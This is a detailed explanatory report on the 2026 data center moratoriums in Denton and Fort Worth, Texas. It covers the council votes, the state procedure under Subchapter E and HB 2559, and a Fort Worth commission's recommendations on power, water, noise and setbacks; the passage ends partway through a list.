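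On July 16, two socialist groups, DSA Denton (the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America) and Revolutionary Front, held a town hall at the Emily Fowler Central Library on the effects of data centers and a possible moratorium or ban. They were also working with the Denton County Green Party and Cooperation Denton, a social ecology group. Laura Coate, co-chair of DSA Denton, wanted residents to organize against the data centers and a proposed AI drone factory. Riley Quinn, who belongs to both host groups, said that even with two data centers already approved, a moratorium still mattered because more proposals would come.

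DSA Denton claimed that the two data centers would contract for enough power for 82,000 homes, in a city of 57,000 households. The figure is reasonable if both sites run at their full combined capacity of 411 MW. Bailey equates QumulusAI's 20 MW with 4,000 homes, or 200 homes per megawatt, and at that rate 411 MW would supply about 82,200 homes. The group also complained about noise from diesel generators and cooling fans, the water needed to fill the cooling systems, and carbon dioxide emissions.

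Concern extended beyond these groups. Council member George Ferrie said in August that he had received "160-something emails" in favor of a moratorium. Stevens also said the issue was not partisan, calling it "a Denton issue."

### The 4-3 vote on August 4

All seven council members wanted to amend the development code, which sets the city's rules for land and buildings. The draft amendments would have required a specific use permit for every data center, limited where data centers could go, and set conditions on cooling and water. The 4-3 split was over whether to pursue a moratorium as well.

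Council members Suzi Rumohr, Joe Holland and Jill Jester wanted only the code amendments, which under the staff's schedule would take effect on October 27, five weeks before the council could vote on a moratorium. Their reasons also included the slow procedure that HB 2559, a 2025 state law, requires for a moratorium, and the data center audit that Governor Abbott had announced the day before. Rumohr said the community wanted "long-term, permanent, meaningful changes" and that the council should spend its meetings on those.

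Stevens answered that the two measures had the same goal and that the council would use a moratorium to get work done, not to "sit around for six months and do nothing." Ferrie called them both "avenues of protection." Watts saw public participation as the main advantage, because each measure required hearings.

The opponents had a good argument about timing, since permanent rules would arrive before a temporary halt and there was no application to stop in the meantime. Puente told the council that several prospective developers had contacted DME but that there was "nothing in the queue." However, the conditions proposed for the code dealt with water and cooling and did not include a test of electrical capacity. A specific use permit would let the council refuse a project, but members would still need to know how much power DME could safely promise.

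Four votes were enough to direct staff to proceed, but adopting a moratorium would take votes from six of the seven members. The supporters would have to win over at least two of the three opponents.

### The opponents join the majority

The opponents changed their votes within two weeks, and on August 18 the council voted unanimously to start the legal process, according to Community Impact's *Denton City Council starts legal process for data center moratorium*. A doubtful member could support this more easily than the final vote because it did not yet halt anything. The majority had also already decided to pursue the code amendments at the same time, so voting yes did not mean giving them up.

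The first public hearing was on September 22, while Core Scientific was seeking more land. The proposed pause exempted the company's existing project, but it might apply to an expansion onto new land if the expansion needed new permits. If the city owned that land, as it owns the current site, the council could also refuse to lease it, even without a moratorium.

City staff told the council that month that pressure on the transmission system had grown since the new developments connected. In a report that month, staff also estimated that the upgrades would cost $300 million. Staff had scheduled the second hearing for October 27, the day they expected the code amendments to take effect.

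The council adopted the 90-day pause 6-0 on December 1, a day earlier than first planned. Six votes was the minimum needed to pass it. According to the KERA report quoted in Isom's Morning Coffee, the council acted because of a shortage of water, electricity and other resources. The Dallas Focal's *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers* (2026) reports that residents had also raised concerns about noise and environmental harm.

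By then the state was pursuing enforcement action against Core Scientific over air pollution. The alleged violations included excessive emissions and failure to get a federal permit required for major sources of pollution. The city doesn't control the case, but it may have made assurances about the next data center harder to accept.

There is no sign that the council's membership changed between August and December. The important turnover was in the spring, before the 4-3 vote. If the same seven members were still serving in December, at least two of Rumohr, Holland and Jester voted for the pause, and all three did if the missing vote was that of an August supporter.

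The news coverage does not explain why they changed sides, but their August arguments had clearly weakened. The city had amended its code to require closed-loop cooling, so work on the pause would no longer take the council's time away from that task. Rosendahl told members on December 1 that the city still needed more technical standards and requirements for studies, so the amendments had not been enough. The slow procedure was almost over, and ending it without a vote would have saved very little. Abbott's audit was also a weaker reason to wait, since The Dallas Focal reported that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa was promising a statewide moratorium in January.

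Even with an extension, the pause would end in May 2027, more than three and a half years before the earliest date staff have given for the transmission upgrades meant to relieve the shortage. The council can use the time to decide how DME should review new requests and how much power it can promise, but developers will be able to apply again while the lines are still near capacity.

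## What must a Texas city do before it can pause development?

Denton's council needed 105 days to turn its August 18 resolution into a pause, and state law required most of that wait. The procedure is in Subchapter E of Chapter 212 of the Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code*, which governs city moratoriums on property development in general. It has four steps:

1. At least 30 days before each public hearing, the city publishes the time and place in a newspaper. It also sends certified mail to anyone who has formally asked for such notices in the previous two years.
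2. The council holds two hearings, the second at least 30 days after the first.
3. Within 12 days of the second hearing, the council gives the ordinance its first reading, which means that it formally takes up the text at a meeting.
4. At least 28 days later, the council gives the ordinance a second reading and takes the final vote. Three-fourths of all members must vote yes.

The city must also issue written findings that justify the pause. Under Subchapter E, the initiating resolution only sets the hearings, so neither city's August vote could stop an application.

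The quickest route to a pause takes about 88 days. A city that publishes its notice on day 0 can hold the first hearing on day 30 and the second on day 60. If the council gives the ordinance its first reading on the night of the second hearing, it can adopt the pause on day 88. San Antonio also considered a pause in 2026, and the city's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* puts the state process at about three months.

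All of these periods are minimum waits except the 12 days, which are a deadline. A council that misses it cannot adopt the ordinance and would have to start again with a new notice. Fort Worth's deadline to begin voting is 12 days after the second hearing, or January 24 on the current schedule. KERA News counted the 12 days from the first hearing, which was the rule until 2025, and that would have put the deadline at November 22.

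### What HB 2559 changed

Until September 1, 2025, a city could finish the process in little more than two weeks and could stop taking applications while it decided. HB 2559, which took effect that day, lengthened nearly every step. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium* prints the deleted rules beside the new ones:

| | Before September 2025 | Now |
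|---|---|---|
| Newspaper notice | 4 days before the hearing | At least 30 days before |
| Temporary halt during the process | From the fifth business day after notice | None |
| Time between hearings | At least 4 days | At least 30 days |
| Council's decision | Complete within 12 days of the first hearing | Begins within 12 days of the second hearing |
| Time between readings | At least 4 days | At least 28 days |
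| Final vote | No special majority | Three-fourths of all members |

Under the old rules, Fort Worth could have followed its August 11 vote by publishing a notice on Friday, August 14, for a hearing on Tuesday, August 18. It could have stopped accepting permit applications on August 21, the fifth business day after the notice, and the council would have had to make its final decision by August 30.

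The most important change is probably the end of the temporary halt, which means a city must now keep taking applications until the final vote. Under the old rules, a developer had about a week to file after the notice appeared, and could then lose access to permits before the council had voted on anything. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, H.B. 2559* presents the bill as a matter of fairness and due process for developers.

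HB 2559 also requires the city council to hold both hearings. Previously, if a city had a zoning commission, the commission held one of them. Fort Worth's Zoning Commission, which rejected the staff's draft rules in July, therefore has no formal part in the moratorium.

The Texas Municipal League, an association of the state's cities, said the law was meant to make moratoriums "harder to adopt and sustain," KERA News reported.

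### Why Denton took 105 days and Fort Worth plans to take 196

Both cities followed the same rules but spaced the steps very differently. The figures below are measured from each council's initiating resolution, and Denton's are correct only if its second hearing took place on October 27 as planned.

| Interval | Legal minimum | Denton | Fort Worth (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first hearing | 30 days | 35 days | 91 days |
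| First hearing to second | 30 days | 35 days | 63 days |
| Second hearing to final vote | 28 days | 35 days | 42 days |
| Total | 88 days | 105 days | 196 days |

Denton took only a week longer than the practical minimum of 98 days. A council that meets on Tuesdays has to leave 35 days between hearings to satisfy the 30-day rule, and the minimum consists of two waits of 35 days and one of 28.

Most of Fort Worth's extra time came at the beginning, because the council waited for the DCIC's report. Under the August schedule, the city did not need to publish its first notice until October 9, 59 days after the council's vote. State law did not require this wait, because a city does not need its written findings until it adopts the ordinance. The council could have held hearings while the commission worked.

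The commission accounts for less of the delay after November 10. Meeting on Tuesdays, the city could have held the second hearing and first reading on December 15 and the final vote on January 12. It instead plans to hold the second hearing on January 12 and vote six weeks later. The statute does not require this longer schedule, though the holidays and the council's calendar may account for some of it.

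San Antonio's plan, which would take about 120 days, fell between the two. Amin Tohmaz, the city's development services director, told the council that a process begun on September 3 could end in late December or early January, according to Deceleration's *Data center moratorium proposal squeaks forward in San Antonio*.

### Nine votes in Fort Worth, six in Denton

The three-fourths rule applies to all members of the council, including any who are absent or recuse themselves. Three-fourths of Fort Worth's 11 members is 8.25, so a pause needs nine votes, or 82 percent of the council. Three-fourths of Denton's seven is 5.25, so a pause there needs six votes, or 86 percent.

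Three members can therefore block a pause in Fort Worth, and two can block one in Denton. Denton's August majority of four was two votes short, though four votes would normally have been enough under the old version of Subchapter E.

An absence has the same effect as a vote against. Denton's council adopted the pause 6-0, and the ordinance would have failed if one member had changed their vote. The council would then probably have had to repeat the whole process, although the statute is unclear. It forbids adoption after "the period prescribed," but since HB 2559 it has set no deadline for the second reading.

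All 11 Fort Worth council members voted to start the process, but that does not commit any of them to support a pause in the final vote. If all seven July supporters still favor a pause in February, they will need two more votes from among Parker, Jamieson, Hill and Lauersdorf.

### The reasons a city may give

A council must also justify the pause on one of the three grounds state law recognizes in Subchapter E. Each requires written findings with a summary of the evidence.

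The first is a shortage of essential public facilities. The city must show that new development would need more than existing facilities can supply. It must identify which facilities are near, at or beyond capacity, how much of that capacity it has committed to the development it wants to pause, and how much revenue from impact fees (charges on new development that pay for infrastructure) it has assigned to the problem. It must also limit the pause to areas where the shortage would occur and to property it has not approved because of the shortage.

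The second ground is a significant need for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations. The city must show that its existing rules cannot prevent the harm and that alternatives to a moratorium would be unsatisfactory. It must also have an approved plan and timetable for meeting the moratorium's objectives.

The third ground applies only to commercial property. The city must show that its existing rules are inadequate to protect residents' health, safety or welfare. Its findings must identify the harm that would occur without a pause, the area and types of property the pause covers, and what the new rules should achieve. The city does not have to show that alternatives would fail.

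Denton used at least two of these grounds. Focal News reported that officials cited limited water, wastewater and electricity capacity and inadequate development regulations. City staff had identified the same two grounds in a June 26 report. FOX 4 reported that the council wanted time to write proper regulations, which fits the third ground.

A city can justify a pause by showing a shortage of "essential public facilities", which the Texas Legislature defines as water, sewer or storm drainage facilities, or street improvements. The definition leaves out electricity, so Denton's best-documented shortage, DME's overloaded transmission lines, does not count.

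Water and sewer do count, but Denton may struggle to show that data centers would exhaust them. The city already requires closed-loop cooling, which uses far less water than evaporative cooling. DME also had no data center requests pending in August, so the city would have trouble showing that it had committed capacity to projects the pause would stop.

Denton could still use its electrical evidence under the other grounds. A city utility's lines might qualify as "other public facilities," since the statute gives police and fire only as examples. The third ground fits better because an overcommitted electric system could harm residents. Rosendahl's statement that DME had no process for preventing this is direct evidence that the existing rules are inadequate.

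Fort Worth does not have to issue findings until it adopts an ordinance, so its ground for the pause has to be inferred from its stated purpose. The city describes the pause as time to complete its regulatory framework, which also points to the third ground. The evidence for that ground is fairly strong, because the city's commission has recommended rules to fill the gaps in its zoning and noise standards.

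A developer could reply that Fort Worth had draft rules ready in June and chose not to adopt them. This objection would be stronger under the second ground, where the city would have to explain why an alternative was unsatisfactory. It is still awkward for the city under the third ground, where the city has to explain what harm would occur without a pause.

Many local governments elsewhere give less justification than Texas requires. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a national survey of 348 moratorium texts on data centers, energy projects and other development, found that fewer than one in four contained the findings courts expect and that 77 percent had no exemptions. A Texas city that copied one of those texts would probably violate Subchapter E.

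### Heavy industrial land

Subchapter E applies only to moratoriums on residential and commercial property. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3461*, a 2005 law, extended the subchapter to commercial property, which it defined as land zoned or authorized for uses other than single-family homes, multifamily homes, heavy industry or quarries. A moratorium on land for heavy industry therefore appears to fall outside the subchapter.

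This could matter in Fort Worth, where the industrial standards that apply to data centers cover light, medium and heavy industrial districts. The statute does not define "heavy industrial use" or specify whether it includes data centers.

The definition can be read in at least two ways. Zoning for heavy industry often permits lighter uses too, so land zoned that way is arguably "authorized for" something other than heavy industry. If so, it counts as commercial property, and the council can pause data centers there by the usual procedure. On a stricter reading, the land is outside Subchapter E, and a city would need some other legal authority to pause projects there.

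Under the stricter reading, if Fort Worth allowed data centers only in heavy industrial zones, as Lydia Faith proposed in July, a later moratorium under Subchapter E might not apply to any site where a developer could build one.

### How long a pause can last

A moratorium expires on the 90th day after the council adopts it, unless the council extends it. The total may not exceed 180 days.

For Denton, the 90th day is Monday, March 1, 2027. The staff's August schedule assumed adoption on December 2, which would have put the 90th day on Tuesday, March 2. Denton's council usually meets on Tuesdays, so it will probably have to vote on an extension in February or call a special meeting on March 1. The city must publish notice at least 15 days before the extension hearing, so no later than February 14. A full extension would end on May 30.

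The extension also needs its own findings, which must identify the remaining problem, describe reasonable progress on it, set a definite end date and summarize evidence that the council will resolve the problem before that date. Denton cannot show this for its transmission lines, because staff do not expect the upgrades before 2031. It might be able to do so for unfinished rules, such as the missing process for reviewing power requests.

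A city may need only an ordinary majority to extend a pause, because Subchapter E requires a three-fourths vote for the original pause but does not repeat that requirement for extensions. Fort Worth seems to read the law this way, since its timetable lists the supermajority for the February vote but not for the possible extension vote on May 18.

After a moratorium ends, the city must wait two years before adopting another that addresses the same harm, affects the same type of property or covers the same area. A citywide pause on data centers might therefore also prevent a pause on warehouses for two years, because the second pause would cover the same area.

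The statute's two-year bar on another data center moratorium applies whether or not a city extends its pause, although the KERA report that Isom's Morning Coffee quoted says it applies if Denton extends. Denton could not adopt another moratorium before March 1, 2029, without an extension, or before May 30, 2029, with a full one. On Fort Worth's tentative schedule, the corresponding dates would be May 24 and August 22, 2029.

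Since HB 2559, these limits have applied to every moratorium under Subchapter E. Before then, the 180-day cap and the two-year bar applied only to commercial moratoriums that did not rely on a shortage of essential facilities. Some cities have still announced longer pauses. Harlingen, in South Texas, adopted a 120-day pause in May 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Harlingen city officials approve 120-day data center moratorium to modernize land regulations* (2026). If Subchapter E governs it, that pause could not have lasted beyond the 90th day without an extension.

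### Which projects escape

Subchapter E protects projects in progress under Chapter 245 of the same code, the state's vested rights law. That chapter generally keeps a project under the rules in effect on the day its developer files the first permit application.

A moratorium may not stop a developer from filing further applications for a vested project, or stop the city from processing them. Nor may it delay a zoning application that the developer filed before the moratorium took effect. In the two cities, the exemptions work out roughly as follows:

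| Project | Position | Effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, Denton | Approved and nearly complete | None on the existing project |
| QumulusAI, Denton | Council approved its land-use permit in January 2026 | None |
| Black Mountain, main campus, Fort Worth | Council approved its site plan in August 2026 | None |
| Black Mountain, additional 80 acres | Zoning application already filed | Cannot delay that application |
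| Edged, Fort Worth | Land already has industrial zoning | Depends on what Edged files before the pause |
| Site under construction in District 7, Fort Worth | Work has begun | None |
| Two proposals outside Fort Worth's limits | In the city's extraterritorial jurisdiction | Outside the pause |

Edged's position is the least certain of these. Its land needs no rezoning, so the company had less reason to file a zoning application. The pause will not stop the project if Edged files a first permit application that vests it before February 23. Otherwise, the pause could delay the project for up to six months.

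Core Scientific's search for more land raises a similar question in Denton. Subchapter E treats new construction and alterations to existing buildings as property development, so a moratorium can cover an expansion. The company might argue that the expansion is part of its existing vested project, but that argument would be harder to make for a separate site with a new lease.

The pause must also include a waiver procedure. An applicant may ask for a waiver by claiming a right under a development agreement or by offering to provide the missing public facilities at its own expense. The council then has ten days to vote on the request but does not have to grant it. In Denton, a developer could offer to pay for transmission upgrades, but payment alone would not make the lines available before 2031. An offer to build water or sewer facilities might be more practical.

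Texas law generally forbids a city from regulating the business or industrial use of property in its extraterritorial jurisdiction, which lies outside the city limits. A pause on land-use approvals therefore would not cover Fort Worth's two outlying proposals, even if the developer of one wants to buy the city's water.

Denton has apparently tried to extend its pause beyond the city limits, to its water and sewer territory and DME's service area. Pearce said the adopted pause covers only the city limits, but the KERA report describes a wider area and is more likely to be right because it lists each area separately.

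Denton probably cannot forbid a data center on land outside its limits, but it may be able to delay an application for city utility service. Even that is uncertain, because Denton Municipal Electric has a duty to serve customers in its area. Subchapter E covers construction and the division of land, not utility connections.

### Does the long notice invite a rush?

The procedure gives developers at least 88 days between the first notice and the final vote, and one application filed in that time may be enough to vest a project. A company can also have the city mail it the hearing dates. Caleb Roberts's fear that developers in Fort Worth would hurry to apply was therefore reasonable.

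So far there is little evidence of a rush in either city. DME had no data center requests in its queue on August 4. When the council adopted the pause almost four months later, Focal News named only Core Scientific and QumulusAI as unaffected projects. It would probably also have named any other developer that had secured vested rights in the meantime. Core Scientific did seek more land in September, but it had also expanded in 2024, when nobody was proposing a moratorium.

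The evidence from Fort Worth is weaker. In mid-November, the city listed four proposed data centers inside its limits. Black Mountain's and Edged's were public before the August vote, so at most two of the four could have been proposed after it. The city does not give filing dates for the other two, and it has been slow to update its page with other changes, so a recent application might be missing. The wait also has more than two months left.

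Other obstacles may have discouraged a rush, including Fort Worth's rule on state grid approval and the lack of spare transmission capacity in Denton.

A city can also adopt permanent rules during the wait, which then apply to any later applications. The three opponents on Denton's council pointed out in August that this can be faster than a moratorium. San Antonio planned a council vote on its amendments for October 15, at least two months before it could have adopted a moratorium.

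## What did the cities set out to study, and what did they find?

Fort Worth spent the first 91 days of its wait on a study. The council asked the DCIC to evaluate data centers in four areas: electricity, water, land use and neighborhoods, and the local economy. The commission could advise but not approve projects or make rules, and the council limited it to matters the city controls. In a Fort Worth Report article republished by KERA News, the commission's chairman, Michael Slattery, said he was looking for "pragmatists" and that the commission was not there to advocate for or against data centers.

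Denton's council relied on reports from its staff and on DME's studies of the power lines. It had already changed part of its development code when it adopted its pause, which gives it until March 1 to work on the rest.

### How the commission worked

Of the eleven voting members, only Ryan Kuithe of QTS worked for a data center operator. David Berzina came from the real estate firm JLL and Andrew Franko from the engineering firm Freese and Nichols. Rick Herring was a regulatory consultant with Principal Financial Group. Nick Fang, who heads a water research center at the University of Texas at Arlington, and Stathis Michaeledes of TCU are engineering professors. John MacFarlane came from the local Sierra Club. Four community seats went to Rusty Fuller of the North Fort Worth Alliance, Tobi Jackson of Fort Worth SPARC, and the two organizers, Krista Erbe and Ambika Sharma. The City of Fort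 Worth also names a fifth community representative, Elisher, who is not on its list of the eleven.

Academics wrote a research brief on each of the four areas, and the commissioners discussed the briefs at their six meetings in September and October. The city lists ten academic partners, seven of them from TCU. Three are economists, and most of the others work in engineering or computer science. The list includes no specialist in acoustics or urban planning, although the land use and noise area had eight of the 19 recommendations, more than any other.

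The commission had six meetings in less than eight weeks, an average of one and a half for each subject. Lauren Ivy Chiong had called the schedule far too short when the council created the commission in August, and the results partly support her view. The commission left low-frequency noise to a pilot study and several environmental questions to the city's 2050 Comprehensive Plan. It also classified some economic questions as beyond "current capacity."

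There are two reasonable replies to her complaint. The commissioners already had the academics' briefs and the staff's June draft to work from. A longer study would also probably have delayed the moratorium, since the council had scheduled its first hearing to follow the report. Some speakers in August had suggested a permanent commission, which could have reported on the most urgent rules first and returned to the harder questions later.

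The city's summary of the final report lists the recommendations but not the votes or dissents on each one, so readers cannot tell from it whether Kuithe and Sharma, for example, supported the same distance between data centers and homes.

### Electricity

Fort Worth has the least authority over electricity, and the commission made only two recommendations about it. Since August 11, the city has required most applicants to prove that the state has approved their grid connection. When a company asks for a tax break, the city also considers the project's status with ERCOT and whether Oncor supports the project.

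On June 2, staff had proposed stricter conditions for tax breaks. Under McEachern's draft, a company would have to make substantial progress through ERCOT's interconnection process before the council's final consideration, and name the end user, the business that will run its computers in the building. Naming the end user would help the city distinguish projects that have a customer from speculative ones, whose developers hope to secure land and power before finding a tenant.

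Mohammad Islam, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Arlington and one of the commission's academic partners, said in KERA News' *Data centers require substantial water, energy* (2026) that data centers are growing faster than ERCOT can add the infrastructure to power them. The article also shows how hard it is to get details from the companies. Meta, the three other current operators in Fort Worth, and Black Mountain did not respond to interview requests, and Edged declined. Islam said in the University of Texas at Arlington's *Data center debate needs more transparency* (2026) that much of the information from companies that build data centers "comes with an agenda behind it."

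The commission's first recommendation would require large power users that apply for city incentives to fill in a standard technical fact sheet, with more detail for larger projects. The second would attach verifiable commitments about the grid to those incentives, subject to review by the regulators. A company might promise to reduce its power use when the grid is short of power.

Both recommendations cover only companies that want money from the city. Edged dropped its request for a tax break in April, so neither would apply to it. The commission could do little more, because a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, makes the PUC responsible for connection standards for users above 75 MW.

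### Water

Fort Worth's water rules were already stricter than its noise or zoning rules. Before the utility serves a new development, the developer must pay for a study of how much water the site will need and how that demand will affect the system. The study determines the size of the meter, which effectively caps the site's water use, according to McEachern. Developers also pay the full cost of extending pipes to their sites and fees that rise with meter size and the amount of water the city allocates.

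In June, staff proposed requiring closed-loop cooling systems and wastewater permits. The council adopted both requirements on August 11, more than three weeks before the commission first met. The commission then recommended a stricter cooling rule, which would require systems to be non-evaporative as well as closed-loop.

The extra word matters because a closed loop only moves heat out of the building. Water circulates through sealed pipes, picks up heat from the servers and carries it outside, where the water has to cool before it returns. Fans can cool it with dry air, but some designs evaporate a separate supply of water in an outdoor tower. A developer could argue that such a system still has a closed loop.

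The commission would allow one exception, adiabatic cooling, which sprays mist into the incoming air to cool it on hot days. The water would have to come from on-site storage, and the utility would not provide extra capacity for it. An operator could fill its tanks slowly and draw on them during the hottest afternoons, when demand from the rest of the city is also high.

Three more recommendations would continue what the city already does: require a statement of each facility's effect on the water supply, review each project before agreeing to serve it, and consider reclaimed water case by case. The only new recommendation would require operators to meter separate uses of water within a site and report the figures to the city. They would also have to keep their actual local consumption separate from replenishment pledges, which are promises to offset water use by paying for conservation or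 restoration, often somewhere else. The city would publish only combined, non-confidential data, so residents might not learn how much water a nearby data center uses.

### What 100 acres of data center uses

McEachern compared the average water use of data centers and houses on 100 acres of Fort Worth land:

| Use of the land | Gallons a month | Compared with houses |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with closed-loop cooling | 0.3–1 million | 15–50 percent |
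| Single-family houses | About 2 million | |
| Data center with evaporative cooling | 4–6 million | 2–3 times as much |

By these figures, closed-loop cooling uses 3 to 5.7 million fewer gallons a month per 100 acres than evaporative cooling. Black Mountain's data center site covers 187 acres. At the same average rates, it would need 0.6 to 1.9 million gallons a month with closed-loop cooling, or 7.5 to 11.2 million with evaporative cooling. Houses on the same land would use about 3.7 million.

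Even at the highest figure, an evaporative data center on 100 acres would use less than a tenth of one percent of the 6.5 billion gallons the utility supplies in an average month.

But acreage is a poor guide to a data center's water use. The water removes heat by evaporating, and the amount of heat depends on how much power the site draws. Each gallon that evaporates removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 4 to 6 million gallons a month would cool a data center that runs steadily at 14 to 21 MW. QumulusAI plans to fit that much power on about four acres in Denton. Core Scientific may draw up to 391 MW on about 78 acres, and at that density a 100-acre site would draw about 500 MW.

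The city gives no megawatt figure for its example. The site may be somewhat larger than 21 MW, because cool weather does some of the cooling without evaporation, but it is probably far smaller than 500 MW. The table therefore seems to understate how much water a dense AI campus would evaporate. This strengthens the case for closed-loop cooling, because a sealed system loses little water even when it carries a lot of heat.

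The comparison also covers only the water that the city delivers to the site. Gas, coal and nuclear power plants generally need cooling water too. *Water Requirements for DC White Paper*, from the University of Texas, counts that cooling water as a data center's indirect water use and notes that such plants produce much of the electricity available to Texas at any time it is needed.

As a rough calculation, suppose a data center runs at a steady 20 MW, all from gas plants that evaporate 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, a typical amount for a modern plant with cooling towers. It would use 14,600 megawatt-hours a month, and the plants would evaporate about 2.9 million gallons to produce them. With closed-loop cooling at the data center, the total would be 3.2 to 3.9 million gallons, well above the 2 million for houses. Wind and solar power need almost no water, so if they supplied half the electricity,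 the total would fall to about the same as for the houses, which use far less power per acre.

Closed-loop cooling with dry air also tends to use more electricity than evaporation, because fans and chillers work harder. In this example, even 20 percent more electricity would add only 0.6 million gallons to water use at the power plants, much less than the 3 million or more saved on site. The extra electricity still adds to demand on the grid. KERA News reported that some newer data centers can switch between water and air as conditions change.

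The power plants may be far from Fort Worth and draw on other rivers and reservoirs, so it is reasonable to leave out their water when assessing whether the city's own utility can serve a site. But that water should be counted when assessing how data centers affect the Texas water supply.

Monthly averages also don't show peak demand. A utility has to build its pipes and treatment plants for the hottest days, when evaporative cooling systems use the most water and residents water their lawns. Most water from household sinks and showers reaches the sewers, and the Tarrant Regional Water District is designing projects to reuse it, but the district cannot recover water that a cooling tower has evaporated.

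### Noise

Fort Worth sets maximum sound levels but exempts industrial districts, the ones where its zoning allows data centers. A data center can therefore run its fans at any volume without breaking those limits, even next to a neighborhood.

The staff's June draft would have based the noise limit on the background level before construction. A developer building within 250 feet of homes would measure that level at the property line for 72 hours. Once open, the data center could not exceed it by more than 5 dBA (decibels adjusted for human hearing). An operator that exceeded the limit would have to pay for the remedy. Operators could test backup generators only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but emergency operation would be exempt.

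An increase of 5 decibels is easy to notice, but a sound must increase by about 10 to seem twice as loud. If a street measured 45 dBA at night, the data center could raise it to 50, about the level of an office on McEachern's chart. A relative limit protects quiet areas well, but the allowed level can rise when several data centers are built near each other. If the next developer's background measurement includes noise from the first data center, the second one could raise the level from 50 to 55. The council could prevent this by using the original background level for every project in an area.

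Low-frequency noise is harder to regulate. Fans, transformers and engines produce a hum that the dBA scale largely discounts, because people hear low tones less well than high ones. The scale subtracts about 16 decibels from a tone at 125 hertz and 26 from one at 63 hertz. But low tones pass through walls more easily, so residents may hear a hum in their bedrooms even when a site complies with its limit. *The Hum Next Door*, by the real estate firm Kidder Mathews, makes this criticism of most local noise ordinances. It reports that Prince William County in Virginia is moving to dBC, which hardly discounts low tones, and to separate limits for different frequency bands.

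Operators can reduce the hum if they plan for it. The Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* recommends sound barriers, thick walls around power plants, and resonators that absorb low frequencies at the loudest machines. The researchers also found that on-site power plants are often at least as noisy as the data centers they serve. They argue that without clear noise rules, residents have no protection and developers don't know what to design for.

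The DCIC recommended requiring a study before construction, a performance standard, measurements to check compliance, and enforcement. These recommendations build on the staff's draft. The city's summary doesn't give a decibel limit. The commission also proposed a pilot study of low-frequency noise at the city's existing data centers, and wider monitoring if the city can afford it.

The pilot study should show whether a dBA limit misses much of the hum. Its results may be less useful for judging future projects, since a larger AI campus with its own power plant could sound quite different.

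### Distance from homes

Fort Worth applies its industrial building rules to data centers, and these require only short setbacks from the property line. At the side of a lot, a building must be set back 50 feet if the neighbors are houses or duplexes, but only 5 feet if they are apartments or other housing. The table compares the current rules with the two proposals.

| | Present rule | Staff draft, June 2 | DCIC, November 10 |
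|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to homes | 50 feet at the side or rear next to houses and duplexes, 5–10 feet next to other housing | 250 feet | 350 feet, more for taller buildings |
| Noise | No maximum in industrial districts | 5 dBA above the earlier background level | Study, performance standard, checks and enforcement |
| Backup generators | No rule specific to data centers | 300 feet from homes, fully screened, tests in weekday working hours | Support for the staff's protections for homes, and easier access to information |
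| Outdoor lighting | No spill into residential districts within 150 feet | Same protection for homes in other districts | Same zero-spill standard, with plan review and measurements on site |

The staff would also have required a 50-foot landscaped strip, a fence, and a row of evergreen trees along residential boundaries. Rooftop cooling equipment would have needed an acoustic barrier one and a half times as tall as the equipment. The commission supported the staff's standards for protecting nearby homes and increased the main distance by 100 feet.

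The staff measured the distance from residential land, but the commission changed this to "sensitive receptors," a planning term that usually includes schools and hospitals as well as homes. The council would have to define the term, and its definition might not include a business such as Weston Gardens.

The extra 100 feet would improve the view more than it would reduce the noise. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it drops by about 3 decibels between 250 and 350 feet, compared with about 17 between 50 and 350 feet. The reduction would be smaller near a long building with fans across its roof. A noise limit that the city enforces would protect neighbors more reliably than another 100 feet.

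How much building land developers would lose to a setback depends on the shape of the site and where the neighbors are. A square site of 100 acres is about 2,090 feet on each side. If homes stood along one boundary, a 350-foot setback would keep buildings off 17 percent of the land, compared with 12 percent at 250 feet. With homes on all four sides, a 350-foot setback would leave 44 percent of the land for buildings, compared with 58 percent at 250 feet. The staff's draft allowed parking and driveways in the setback, so developers could still use some of that land.

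Sharma had asked the Zoning Commission in July for a buffer of at least a mile. A one-mile buffer around a single house rules out data centers on about 2,000 acres, while a 350-foot buffer rules them out on about nine. A mile would probably have excluded most of the city, and the moratorium statute doesn't let cities prohibit a lawful land use, which shows how cautious the council would have to be. The recommended distance is closer to the 300 feet that the council required for Black Mountain in August (Lopez, 2026, *Fort Worth OKs $10B data center site plan with more green space*).

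None of the recommendations, as the city summarizes them, would remove data centers from light or medium industrial districts, a change Lydia Faith had requested in July. A developer that already owns suitably zoned land and follows the new standards could apparently still build without a council vote on the project.

In the trade-press article *Fort Worth's Data Center Test*, Chernicoff (2026) suggests that the proposed framework could make compatibility with neighbors a measurable engineering requirement. The distances are already measurable, but the council still has to decide how to measure low-frequency noise and what happens to an operator that fails the noise test.

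### Generators, heat and crowded neighborhoods

Four of the commission's six new recommendations fall under land use. One is the noise pilot study, and the other three concern effects that grow when several data centers are close together.

Backup generators are the clearest case. The TCEQ sets permit requirements based on each site's equipment and design, which may not account for the combined exhaust of several neighboring sites. The staff's limit on testing hours could concentrate the exhaust, because every operator would have to run its tests during the same 45 hours a week. The commission wants the city to make information about generators easy to find and to address clusters of them in the 2050 Comprehensive Plan or a related environmental plan, but neither step would limit the number of generators.

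The commission made a similar proposal about heat. A 100 MW site on 100 acres would release somewhat more heat than the same land receives from the sun, averaged over day and night. Closed-loop cooling may make this more noticeable nearby, because dry coolers blow hot air, while evaporative towers carry much of the heat away in water vapor. How far the warmth spreads depends on the wind and the site's layout, and the commission left it to the city's planners to work that out.

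The last of these recommendations responds to complaints like Letitia Wilbourn's that industry keeps being built in the same neighborhoods. The council had asked the commission to consider how to keep data centers from concentrating in historically industrial or underserved areas. The commission recommended a profile of the surrounding community for every proposed data center and asked the city to address the cumulative burden in its long-term plans. Council members could use a profile to see what burdens a neighborhood already bears, but it would not give them legal grounds to refuse a project that meets the zoning standards.

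### Does the report support a pause?

The commission did not have to say whether Fort Worth should adopt a moratorium, and none of its 19 recommendations concerns one. The city describes the report and the moratorium as separate matters. Still, the report affects the argument over a moratorium, because a pause is meant to give the city time to write rules.

By the city's count, eight recommendations continue current practice, five build on the staff's June proposals, and six are new:

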